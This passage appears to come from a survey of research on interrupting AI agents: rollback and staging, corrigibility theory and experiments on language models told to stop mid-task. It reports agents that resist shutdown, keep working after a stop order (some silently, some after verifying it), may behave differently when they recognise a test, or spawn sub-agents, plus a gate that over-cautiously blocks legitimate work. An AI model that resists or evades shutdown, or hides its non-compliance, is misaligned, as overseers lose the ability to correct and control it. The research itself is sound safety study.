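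Few published designs offer any kind of rollback. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) reviewed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. Only 27 provided a way to roll back decisions that depended on that information, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required after the information had been corrupted. These figures are estimates from a selected group of works, but Ding and colleagues deliberately searched for work on rollback, so a less targeted search would probably have found a smaller share.

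Compensation has a longer history in databases. A database can normally treat several changes as one transaction, which either happens completely or has no effect. But a transaction that lasts for hours can delay others who need the same data. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting such a job into shorter transactions, each with its own compensating transaction. The database then guarantees that either all the steps finish or the compensating transactions repair the partial result.

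An agent arranging a trip might book a flight, then a hotel, then a car. If someone halts it after the hotel booking, the system cancels the hotel and then the flight. Other people can see each booking as soon as the agent makes it, so another guest may already have lost the last room. The cancellations can also fail. Shavit and colleagues and an engineering post on tianpan.co both recommend preparing compensating steps in advance, because the model may be unable to work out how to undo its actions. The post also suggests recording every intended action before it runs, so that a user who presses stop can see what has happened and what is still in progress.

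Staging holds back an agent's outside effects until the agent has finished and the result has been checked. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this by intercepting each tool call before it takes effect. Changes to local files go into a shadow state, a private copy that the agent can read and edit as if it were the real one. Messages and other outside actions go into an outbox. When the task ends, Cordon checks the combined result against the user's intent, the agent's permissions and the system's rules. If the result passes, Cordon updates the real files and releases the outbox actions. If not, it discards the shadow state and the outbox.

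The combined check can find problems that aren't visible in any single step. An agent investigating a computer failure might read a log that contains a password, summarise it and post the summary to a staff channel. Each step looks routine, but together they could disclose the password. On 45 workflows built to contain such risks, an agent without protection carried out the harmful action every time. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 of the 45 in time, and Cordon stopped them all. The workflows covered the kinds of risk that Cordon was designed to catch, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would catch other kinds.

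Cordon's costs were moderate in the same tests:

- When users approved the risky actions, the average task took 31.35 seconds instead of 25.55, an increase of 23% that includes waiting for approval.
- Leaving out the wait, Cordon's own work took up 22–23% of the running time. Tasks still finished sooner than without Cordon because it often cut long, risky runs short. Ordinary tasks may not show that saving.
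- In a separate test of failed runs, discarding the agent's changes took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the work could resume correctly in all 15 trials. The strongest alternative, based on Git, took 21.74 milliseconds and passed 12 of 15.

Halting an agent before the commit therefore leaves little to clean up, since nothing has left the outbox. Like other systems, Cordon can't take a message back after the commit. If a crash interrupts a command halfway, a person has to review what happened. Cordon also can't protect against a tool whose effects it doesn't detect.

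Staging the payment run would mean holding all forty payments until the company had compared the account numbers with last month's. If the agent were halted before the release, no payment would be final, although the first supplier would have to wait for the whole list. Staging suits this task because no payment depends on another. The agent rebooking a hotel might need the new hotel's confirmation before it can arrange a taxi, and the hotel can't confirm a request that hasn't been sent. Such a task has to be committed in several steps, each of which can't be undone afterward.

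A harness could also refuse any action it cannot undo. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested a gate in *POLAR* that looks for a sequence of undoing steps before it allows a tool call. It scores each step from 0 to 1 and judges the sequence by its lowest score, so a single irreversible step gives the whole sequence a score of zero. The gate improved average task scores in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and domain. In airline bookings, it raised the scores of four of the six models but lowered those of the two strongest. In retail, it lowered the scores of five of the six. Some useful work is irreversible, and a gate that blocks it can leave customers without the help they asked for.

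### When an abrupt stop causes the harm

Some systems are dangerous to stop. Perez explains that a running chemical plant keeps heat, pressure and reactive materials under control, and that an abrupt halt can release them. For example, a pump may circulate water to cool a reactor whose contents produce heat. Cutting all power stops the pump, but the reaction continues and the temperature rises. Operators instead stop the supply of ingredients and keep the pump running until the reaction dies down.

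US safety rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators", and a court order halting dangerous work must allow the work to stop in a "safe and orderly manner". If an agent controls a cooling system, the safe state is one in which something else has taken over that job, because halting the agent first would be like cutting power to the pump.

The immediate and controlled stops in machinery standards are Categories 0 and 1 in a set of three. Universal Robots' *Glossary* describes all three for a robot arm:

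| Category | What happens to the arm | Closest equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once and every joint brakes as fast as possible, so the arm may leave its path | The owner revokes all access immediately |
| 1 | The arm stops under control on its planned path, and then power goes off | The harness completes or compensates for the current steps, and then loses access |
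| 2 | The arm stops under control and power stays on | The agent pauses and keeps its access |

Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* gives the same three categories under a US standard for industrial machinery. It treats an ordinary emergency stop as Category 1, so an emergency doesn't always call for the most abrupt stop.

A controlled stop of the payment agent would first block new payments, then keep the bank connection open while the company withdrew the 12 payments that were not yet final, and then close the connection. A controlled stop of the agent changing hotels would let the new booking go through before cutting access. Universal Robots uses the more abrupt Category 0 stop when the arm exceeds a safety limit or the safety-related part of its control system develops a fault. If an intruder had taken over the hotel agent's harness, the owner would have similar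 reason to revoke the agent's access at once and find the traveller a room by hand.

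## Whether an agent has reason to accept interruption

A controlled stop depends partly on the agent's cooperation. If an accountant tells the payment agent to finish its current payment and close down, the agent must not request more payments or interfere with the company's controls. An owner who can't count on this has to stop the agent abruptly, and accept that some work may be left unfinished. Researchers have therefore asked whether a system that pursues a goal has any reason to accept a stop, and how a designer could give it one.

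The behaviour that designers want is usually called corrigibility, an idea Nate Soares and colleagues introduced in 2015. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it does not manipulate or deceive them. It also tends to repair safety measures that break, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as the system changes. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, sets a narrower target, an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He includes competence because developers might choose a useful agent that resists shutdown over a useless one that doesn't.

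In most of this work, words such as "prefer" describe behaviour. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) defines an agent as preferring one option to another if it would reliably choose the first, and as lacking a preference if it would choose between them at random. The definition doesn't require the agent to feel anything.

### The argument that an agent will resist

The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarises the argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A robot sent to fetch coffee fails if someone switches it off on the way, so protecting its off switch helps it succeed, even if nobody gave it an instinct for survival. The same reasoning applies to most other goals. The argument rests on four premises, and researchers have proposed designs that make each of them false.

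| Premise | Designs that make it false |
|---|---|
| The agent takes the chance of a stop into account and can affect it | Safe interruptibility keeps interruptions out of what the agent learns |
| The agent ranks long and short runs by how far each advances its goal | Incomplete preferences leave runs of different lengths unranked |
| Continuing advances the goal further than stopping | In the off-switch game, a stop order is evidence that continuing would do harm. In shutdown-seeking designs, shutdown is the goal |
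| No other goal outweighs the gain from continuing | Lexical priority ranks obeying a stop order above everything else |

The first premise is false of some existing systems. Thornley's example is MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that has no information that people could shut it down and no way to prevent them. However, an agent with an email account and a command line might learn of a planned shutdown and be able to interfere.

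In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that supporters of the argument often neglect the agent's other goals. Staying on may help with one goal but conflict with another, such as respect for what people want. His main target is the prediction that agents would resist shutdown even when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. That prediction needs especially strong premises, because a catastrophe would also ruin many of the goals an agent might have. Weaker premises are enough to predict that an agent would resist an ordinary halt. A few misdirected payments would interfere with very few goals, so an agent could have many goals besides its task and still gain by finishing the list.

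In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to derive resistance to shutdown from the way agents learn. They assume that training determines an agent's behaviour only in situations it has met, and that the agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits those situations. Suppose one such goal favours shutdown in a new situation. If the agent cares enough about the future, swapping the value of shutdown with the value of a state it could keep returning to gives another goal that favours staying on. If there are many such states, goals that favour shutdown are a small minority.

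Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these goals are equally likely, because current models carry lessons from familiar cases to new ones. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never encountered one. How well a model's training on stop orders carries over to new tasks is therefore an empirical question, and researchers have begun to measure this in language models.

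### Learning that ignores interruptions

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. If a supervisor often stops a warehouse robot in a certain corridor, the robot may receive less reward there and learn to avoid the corridor. It would then be avoiding interruptions without understanding what an off switch is.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong addressed this in 2016 with a definition of safe interruptibility. El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, restate it using an interruption scheme with three parts:

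- *I* is the signal, which equals 1 while someone presses the button and 0 otherwise.
- θ*ₜ* is the probability that the agent gives way to the signal at time *t*.
- π^INT is the interruption policy, the behaviour that replaces the agent's own, such as standing still.

At each moment the agent follows π^INT with probability *I* × θ*ₜ*, and its own policy the rest of the time. If θ*ₜ* is 0.9, it obeys nine presses in ten. Occasionally ignoring a press lets the agent keep learning what its own actions would lead to. Over time θ*ₜ* rises towards 1, so the agent comes to obey almost every press. The learning process is safely interruptible if the policy it produces, once interruptions are removed, approaches the best policy for a world without them.

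Whether an algorithm has this property depends on how it estimates the value of an action. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, they move their estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), taking the best action *a*′ available next

Sarsa: *r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action the agent actually takes next

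Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next state, and γ is a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Suppose the corridor leads to a delivery worth 10, but the supervisor turns the robot back on half its trips, and those trips earn nothing. A detour where nobody interrupts the robot is worth 8. With γ equal to 1, the corridor's value under Sarsa is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the robot learns to take the detour. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action even when the supervisor forces a different one, so the corridor's value is 10 and the robot keeps using it.

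Sarsa needs only a small change to become safely interruptible: when the supervisor forces an action, the update target uses the action that the agent's own policy would have chosen. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a simple test for safe interruptibility. An agent crosses a grid by a path with a 50% chance of interruption, and it can disable the interruption by taking a longer route over a button. An agent that maximises its reward uses the button, while a safely interruptible one ignores it.

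The result covers only what an agent learns from interruptions over a very long period. Q-learning is safely interruptible only if the agent explores enough, and policy-gradient methods, which developers often use to train language models, are not safely interruptible by default. A more serious limit is that safe interruptibility does not stop an agent from planning to avoid interruption. A language-model agent might read in an email that its owner plans to stop it and work out a way to prevent this, even if it has never been interrupted.

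Groups of agents raise another difficulty, because an agent can learn from interruptions to its neighbours. If the supervisor keeps stopping one robot in the corridor, a second robot that has never been stopped may find the way blocked and learn to stay out. So El Mhamdi and colleagues require that interruptions neither prevent agents from exploring nor change how they update their estimates. They found conditions that guarantee this for agents that learn from everyone's actions together. Those conditions were not enough for agents that each learn separately, but such agents could meet the requirement if they detected interruptions and discarded the affected experience. A company that halts one of several learning agents may therefore have to inform the others.

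### The stop order as information

An agent can also learn from a stop order that it has made a mistake. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that wants what its human wants but is unsure what that is. The agent is considering an action worth *U* to the human. It can act at once without allowing a stop, switch itself off for a value of 0, or defer by proposing the action and letting the human decide.

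If the human knows *U* and chooses rationally, she lets the agent proceed when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. The outcome is therefore worth *U* or 0, whichever is larger, and the agent's expected value from deferring is E[max(*U*, 0)]. This is at least as large as the expected value of acting, E[*U*], or of switching off, 0, because max(*U*, 0) is never below *U* or 0. If the agent thinks *U* could be positive or negative, deferring is strictly better than both.

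Suppose *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The gain of 4 comes from the harm the human prevents. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whatever the value of *U*, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10(1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10*e* = 6 − 10*e*. This is more than 2 if she errs less than 40% of the time. If she decided by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth only 1, because her choice would carry no information.

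In the game, a stop does no harm because the agent waits before it begins. Stopping an agent midway can do a lot of harm, such as leaving a traveller who has lost one hotel room without another. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not model this harm, but the example is easy to extend. Suppose the agent starts work, leaves its off switch alone, and gets −*k* instead of 0 if the human halts it. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4*k* = 6 − 0.4*k* if she makes no mistakes and *k* is at most 10.

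| Cost of a halt, *k* | Value of deferring | Error rate below which deferring beats acting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 40% |
| 5 | 4 | about 18% |
| 10 | 2 | none |

At *k* = 10 a halt does as much damage as the bad action, so deferring no longer has an advantage. Mistakes also matter more as *k* rises, because a needless halt causes damage as well as losing a good result. Staging, checkpoints and prepared compensation make a stop easier to clean up after. They also lower *k*, which gives this kind of agent a stronger reason to accept the stop.

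The agent's reason to defer also weakens as it becomes more certain of *U*. If it is sure, deferring is optimal only if the human never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool. But an agent that is wrongly sure of itself would also withhold the off switch from a competent accountant, just when a stop was most needed.

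Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that an agent learning from the choices of people who sometimes err stays under their supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what they want. They add that a person choosing between two options she can't compare may choose differently on different days. An agent could mistake this for poor judgement and have less reason to defer to her.

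A harder problem arises when the agent knows something the human doesn't. The payment agent might have read a supplier's message confirming a new account number, while the accountant sees only an unfamiliar number and sensibly stops the payment. If the agent can't pass the message on, it serves the company better by paying without asking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that private information can make an agent avoid shutdown even when the human is rational and both want the same outcome. Some basic measures that seem likely to help can make the problem worse. The problem is a serious objection to expecting agents to accept interruption when they read thousands of documents their owners have never seen.

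### Why indifference is hard to design

An agent might instead be indifferent to whether anyone stops it. Thornley's three theorems suggest that this is difficult to achieve in a useful agent.

The First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Suppose it puts the chance of a press at 50% if it leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent one and 90% if it tries to cause one. If it prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent the press. If it prefers the outcome in which someone presses the button, it will reliably try to cause that. The proof assumes six conditions:

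- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers.
- It doesn't care about shifts in probability between outcomes to which it is indifferent.
- It looks at least one step ahead.
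- It doesn't care about the attempt to manipulate the button as such, only about what follows.

The Second Theorem suggests that agents will often have such preferences. It keeps the first two conditions and adds completeness, which means that the agent either prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. If it is indifferent, even the smallest improvement to one option makes it prefer that option. Thornley gives the example of an agent that can discover 0 to 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, which makes 36 pairs of one short and one long run. If it always prefers more facts within runs of the same length, it can be indifferent between the two runs in at most 6 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a preference about when it shuts down.

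According to Thornley's Third Theorem, a patient agent will sacrifice something to cause or prevent its shutdown. He assumes that a number can represent how well the agent does at each step, and that its preferences depend only on these numbers and the time of shutdown. He keeps completeness, transitivity and independence from other options, and adds minimal patience, which means that in at least one case the agent gives up something now for more later. Say it prefers finding 4 facts today and 8 tomorrow to finding 5 on each day. If it also prefers 5 on each day to finding 5 today and then shutting down, it must prefer 4 today and 8 tomorrow to shutting down after 5, so it would give up a fact today to keep running tomorrow. If it preferred the shutdown, a similar argument shows that it would give something up to bring it about. More patient agents will give up more, although patience is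 part of what makes an agent useful.

Thorstad points out that in these theorems, nobody has asked the agent to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. An agent might prefer to keep running in general but prefer to shut down once someone asks. The request is evidence that continuing would be harmful, as in the off-switch game. An agent that cares about people's wishes may also consider evading a request bad in itself, and so violate the condition that it is indifferent to manipulating the button.

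Thornley doubts that training could reliably instil such an aversion, because whether an action counts as resisting shutdown depends on what people want. An agent may avoid shutdown by pleasing the user, for example, but not by manipulating them. Thorstad replies that an agent that doesn't do everything people want may still heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe. This reply is weaker for everyday halts. An accountant's message that some account numbers look wrong is hardly an emphatic warning, and an agent could easily trust its own reading of the list over the message.

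### No preference about when to stop

Thornley himself proposes giving up completeness. He gives the example of a person who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream. Adding chocolate chips improves the mint, but she may still have no preference between the two. If so, her preferences are incomplete, because improving one option did not make her prefer it.

He wants agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, a condition he calls POST. Such an agent prefers a ten-minute run that earns more money to one that earns less, but it has no preference between a ten-minute run and an hour-long one, however much better either becomes.

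Thornley argues that an agent with no preference between running for different lengths of time need not choose at random whether to allow a shutdown. He reasons that a competent agent is never certain how long it will run, so each of its options gives some probability to every possible length. If it has no preference between lengths, he argues, it won't sacrifice anything to make one length more likely, just as someone who likes every flavour on a prize wheel equally won't bribe the seller to bias the spin. He calls this property Neutrality. Together with the assumption that an agent never picks an option it ranks below another available one, Neutrality implies that the agent will allow shutdown whenever resisting would require a sacrifice.

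His example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips. It gives up one paperclip by resisting shutdown, but resisting makes a longer run much more likely.

| Choice | Total if it runs for one step | Total if it runs for two steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

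An agent that maximises its average resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the choices separately for each length, finds that allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip in both cases, and allows it. The neutral agent doesn't resist even though its goal is badly wrong. Thornley therefore offers POST as an extra safeguard in case developers fail to give an agent the right goals.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, train agents towards POST with a reward called DReST. The agent repeats the same task many times without remembering how long its earlier runs lasted. In repetition *i*, collecting a coin of value *c* earns

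*r* = λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

Here *a* is the number of times the agent has already chosen a run of this length, and *k* is the number of lengths available (not the *k* used above). *m* is the most it could collect in a run of this length, and λ is a constant below 1, which was 0.9 in the experiments. With two lengths to choose from, an agent that chose the long run in its first two attempts has its reward multiplied by 0.9 if it chooses the long run again, and by about 1.11 if it switches to the short one. Because it can't remember its earlier choices, its best policy is to pick a length at random and then do as well as possible in the time it has.

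In small grid puzzles they had not seen in training, DReST agents collected 11% or 18% more of the coins available for their chosen length than ordinary agents did, depending on the learning algorithm. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random prevented the agents from fitting the training puzzles too closely.

A later write-up, *Towards shutdownable agents*, extends the work to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training used 2,048 prompts in which the model chose between short and long runs with known results. The more demanding test used 500 prompts of a different kind, built like the paperclip example. In these, the model could raise its average score by making an early shutdown less likely, but it would then score lower at every run length.

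| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts on which this was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The training clearly carried over to a new kind of choice, but a 30% chance of interfering with a shutdown is still well above zero. The models were also choosing from written options and had no tools they could use to resist. Llama overgeneralized from the training and became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so improved its score for every length.

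When the trained Qwen model could influence shutdown at no loss to itself, it was close to indifferent about doing so. This matches a gap in the theory, which doesn't guarantee that an agent will allow shutdown if it can resist without giving anything up. An agent in that position might well ignore a stop order.

POST also doesn't prevent an agent from starting sub-agents that keep running. The write-up's response is that exact copies would be neutral too, and that a neutral agent wouldn't give anything up to hide them. A person would still have to find and stop them. *Human Control* (2023) allows for this in its definition of the shutdown problem, which separates the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself. The shutdown is complete only when every sub-agent has stopped.

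Thorstad's main objection is that neutral agents perform worse. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or press a button for more time and collect two. An ordinary agent always presses the button, while a neutral one presses it half the time and averages 1.5 coins. The loss grows without limit as the longer run offers more coins. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness excludes this loss because it compares each agent only with the best result for the length it chose. They designed the measure this way deliberately, since an agent that always went for the longer run would have the preference they want to avoid. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful in realistic settings, where lengths are uncertain, but the experiments have not yet tested this.

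### Absolute priority for the stop command

Another approach lets the agent care about finishing its task but ranks obedience first. Benavoli and colleagues begin with an agent that adds the value of obeying a stop order to the value of its task. If obedience is worth 100 and finishing the task is worth 101, the agent disobeys. Raising the value of obedience doesn't fix this, because the agent will still disobey when the task is worth more. An agent that always valued shutting down more than its task would be useless, so the agent should prefer to stop after a person says "shut down" and to continue after a person says "don't shut down."

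Their solution is lexical priority, which works like alphabetical order. A dictionary compares the first letters of two words and looks at the second letters only if the first are the same. The agent likewise compares its options by whether they obey the stop order, and considers the task only when they tie. Obedience is then worth infinitely more than any task. Such utilities are called non-Archimedean, because no number of small gains adds up to the larger one.

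The weak point of this proposal is training, because Benavoli and colleagues concede that such a preference is hard to learn from examples of people's choices. Any finite set of examples fits a very large but finite value for obedience just as well as an infinite one, so the examples can't show which the agent has learned. A large finite value might still be enough in practice, as long as the agent never meets a task that seems important enough to outweigh it.

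Absolute priority also causes problems when an agent is unsure whether a stop order exists. If the payment agent could slightly reduce the risk of missing an order by checking its messages again, it would put that check ahead of any payment, and might never pay anyone. Taken literally, the rule also ignores the state in which a halt leaves the work. The agent would finish the traveller's second hotel booking before stopping only if the stop order included that instruction.

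### Shutdown as the main goal

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, examines the idea of making shutdown the system's primary goal and useful work its secondary one. A system too weak to shut itself down would do the useful work, but one more powerful than its developers expected would shut itself down, much as a safety valve opens when the pressure gets too high.

Conitzer imagines one sandbox (a closed software environment) inside another, with an off switch between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any dangerous ability would let the system out to reach the switch. For example, visiting a particular public web page could open the inner sandbox. A system that gained unrestricted access to the web could then shut itself down immediately, and would have no reason to use its new access for anything else.

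He proves informally that developers would never create a dangerous system if four assumptions hold:

- For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test a system with that lower level of ability before they build a stronger one.
- That system immediately escapes and presses the switch.
- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

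The last assumption is probably the hardest to satisfy. A company whose system keeps shutting itself down has a commercial reason to strengthen the inner sandbox until the system does its job, and a competitor may do so first. Conitzer raises this problem himself and notes that it also affects other safety methods that rely on shutting a system down after a warning sign.

The reward could also prevent shutdown. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a system whose human wants it to shut down, but which has come to value steps towards shutdown for their own sake. It might stay on indefinitely to keep taking those steps.

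In everyday work, a shutdown-seeking agent has the opposite fault from one that resists shutdown. If the accountant stops the payment agent whenever she sees a wrong payment, an agent that wants to be shut down has a reason to send one. Conitzer's alternative is to promise the agent a shutdown in return for doing a reasonable job. This helps only if good work leads to shutdown sooner or more reliably than bad work does.

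He also considers a system that works well for so long that people come to depend on it, and then discovers how to reach its switch. To make this less likely, he suggests that the ways out of the inner sandbox should be puzzles that a system solves either at once or never.

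## What current agents do when told to stop mid-task

Theory gives reasons why an agent might resist a stop, and experiments on language models measure how often agents carry on after being told to stop. The experiments also show that an agent may not notice the order at all. A stop order sent as a message works only if the agent notices and obeys it. A harness can also force a stop by ending the run, regardless of how the agent responds.

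### Noticing an order and obeying it

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, measured separately whether an agent noticed an order to stop and whether it obeyed. The agent had to check the health of a real server, reporting disk space, memory, load and the busiest programs, and then write a summary. It chose its own commands and typically used about four. After the first or second command, it received an order to stop, issue no further commands and report what it had done so far.

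The order to stop either appeared at the end of the output from the agent's latest command, where a server could realistically put it, or arrived as a message in the conversation, like an instruction from a user. An agent counted as having noticed the order if its final message mentioned it, and as having stopped only if it ran no more commands.

| Model | Where the order appeared | Noticed | Stopped |
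|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Conversation | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini, repeat test | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Command output | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

The two OpenAI models did not stop in any of the first 40 trials. They ran essentially the rest of the health check, which averaged only about 2.5 more commands because the task was short. When the order came through the conversation, they tended to finish the work and then mention that someone had asked them to stop. If the payment agent did the same after the accountant's order at second 100, it would send all 20 remaining payments before mentioning the order.

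Moving the order into the conversation made the agents notice it but did not make them obey. The score of 0 for command output may understate how often agents noticed the order there, since an agent could have read it without mentioning it later.

Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of its 20 trials (80%). In at least three of the other four, it noticed the order and carried on. With so few trials, its true rate of stopping could plausibly be between 56% and 94%. All three models are old by the standards of late 2026, so these figures are weak evidence of how often current agents stop, but they show that models can respond very differently to the same order in the same task.

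The OpenAI models were more willing to stay off a server than to abandon a task. When a login notice prohibited automated access, GPT-4o withdrew in 15 of 20 trials and GPT-4o-mini in all 20. Munirathinam suggests that withdrawing is easier before the agent has started work. But the login notice was also worded differently, banning AI agents from the server entirely, so timing may not explain the whole gap. In a smaller test, GPT-4o went ahead in four of five trials when its instructions said that the owner had authorised the check. An owner might well want this, but it means that an agent's other instructions can affect whether it obeys a stop order.

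### Newer models and signed orders

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. Each test took a record of an agent working on a software task, cut it off partway through, added a stop request and asked a model to respond. The records came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. Testing every model on 50 tasks or sessions from each source, with six kinds of request and ten cutoff points, made 63,000 tests.

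The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or check a digital signature to confirm that the stop request came from a trusted operator. Postponing, refusing and continuing the task all counted as non-compliance. In separate runs on the two benchmarks, the request was plain text that the model could not verify.

| Model | SWE-bench, signed | SWE-bench, unsigned | Terminal-Bench, signed | Terminal-Bench, unsigned |
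|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 8.7% | 11.7% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 11.0% | 3.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 23.0% |

Agents usually complied with signed requests. On SWE-chat, Qwen failed to comply with 6.1% of them, Kimi and DeepSeek with less than 2%, and the other four models always complied. Much of the remaining resistance in the unsigned runs could be reasonable caution, since anyone who can put text into a file the agent reads could fake a stop order. But the unsigned runs omitted three things at once (the named operator, the signature check and the reminder to use it), so they cannot show which mattered most.

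Agents sometimes did not comply even after confirming the signature on a stop request. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the check confirmed the request was genuine. In one benchmark test, Kimi verified a shutdown request but postponed shutting down because it had finished a repair and not yet submitted it. In another, Kimi received an order to terminate because it had used 95% of its token budget, and took this as a reason to apply its repair quickly.

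On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason agents gave for not complying was doubt about the request, at 38.6% of non-compliant responses, while 22.0% put the task first. On SWE-bench, more than half gave no reason. The stated reasons may not be the true causes of the behaviour, but they suggest different remedies. Signing a stop order can resolve doubts about who sent it, but won't persuade an agent to leave a task unfinished.

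The wording of the request also mattered. On SWE-chat, agents failed to comply with a plain order to stop 2.7% of the time overall, and Qwen failed to comply 18.2% of the time. When agents were told that the requesting team had cancelled the task and would not use the changes, the overall rate was 0.3%, possibly because cancelling the task removes the reason to finish it.

Few of the agents that carried on said so. In the unsigned runs, 77% of non-compliant responses did not stop, formally postpone or formally refuse. An operator who watched only for refusals would miss most of these agents. The responses don't show how many agents overlooked the request rather than reading and ignoring it.

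The test is broad, but it covers only the moment when a model responds to a request. Biyani and colleagues blocked any further task commands, so they could not check whether an agent that agreed to stop would stay stopped. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send a stop order would have scored as fully compliant. The tasks were also all in software.

Models may behave better if they recognise a test. Two other models estimated the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. Their estimates averaged 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 average for transcripts of real use. The SWE-chat results are therefore the better guide to deployed coding agents, although these estimates don't show whether the tested model recognised a test.

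### Changing the task midway

Interruptibility also includes redirecting an agent. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on websites when the user changes the request partway through a task. Its benchmark, InterruptBench, uses 165 tasks on sites such as a shop, a forum and a map. The user might add a missing detail, correct a mistake or drop a requirement. The message arrives after the agent has taken 60% as many actions as it took in an uninterrupted run, and the agent continues from that point.

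Of the six models tested, Claude Opus 4.5 was the strongest and Mistral Large 3 the weakest. The table shows the share of tasks they completed the way the user ultimately wanted. For comparison, it includes runs in which the agent never received the user's change.

| Change | Opus, told | Opus, not told | Mistral, told | Mistral, not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added detail | 55% | 13% | 22% | 8% |
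| Corrected mistake | 54% | 2% | 18% | 2% |
| Dropped requirement | 52% | 30% | 19% | 13% |

Both models used the new information, but even Opus failed nearly half the tasks. Zou and colleagues didn't report how often the agents would have succeeded with the full request from the start, so some failures may have occurred because the websites were hard to use rather than because the agents struggled to change course. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better.

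An agent can accept a change without acting on it. In one failed run, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user gave a different starting point. It acknowledged the message but left the old address in the map's form, so its answer was for the wrong journey. In a successful run, the agent replaced the address and recalculated both routes. A reply such as "understood" is weak evidence that the work has changed, so an owner who redirects an agent needs to check what it does next.

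### Unfinished work or self-preservation

The best-known reports of resistance come from Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research. According to Munirathinam's summary, they warned agents in more than 100,000 trials that a shutdown would come before the task was finished, and several models interfered with the shutdown, in up to 97% of trials even when explicitly told to allow it.

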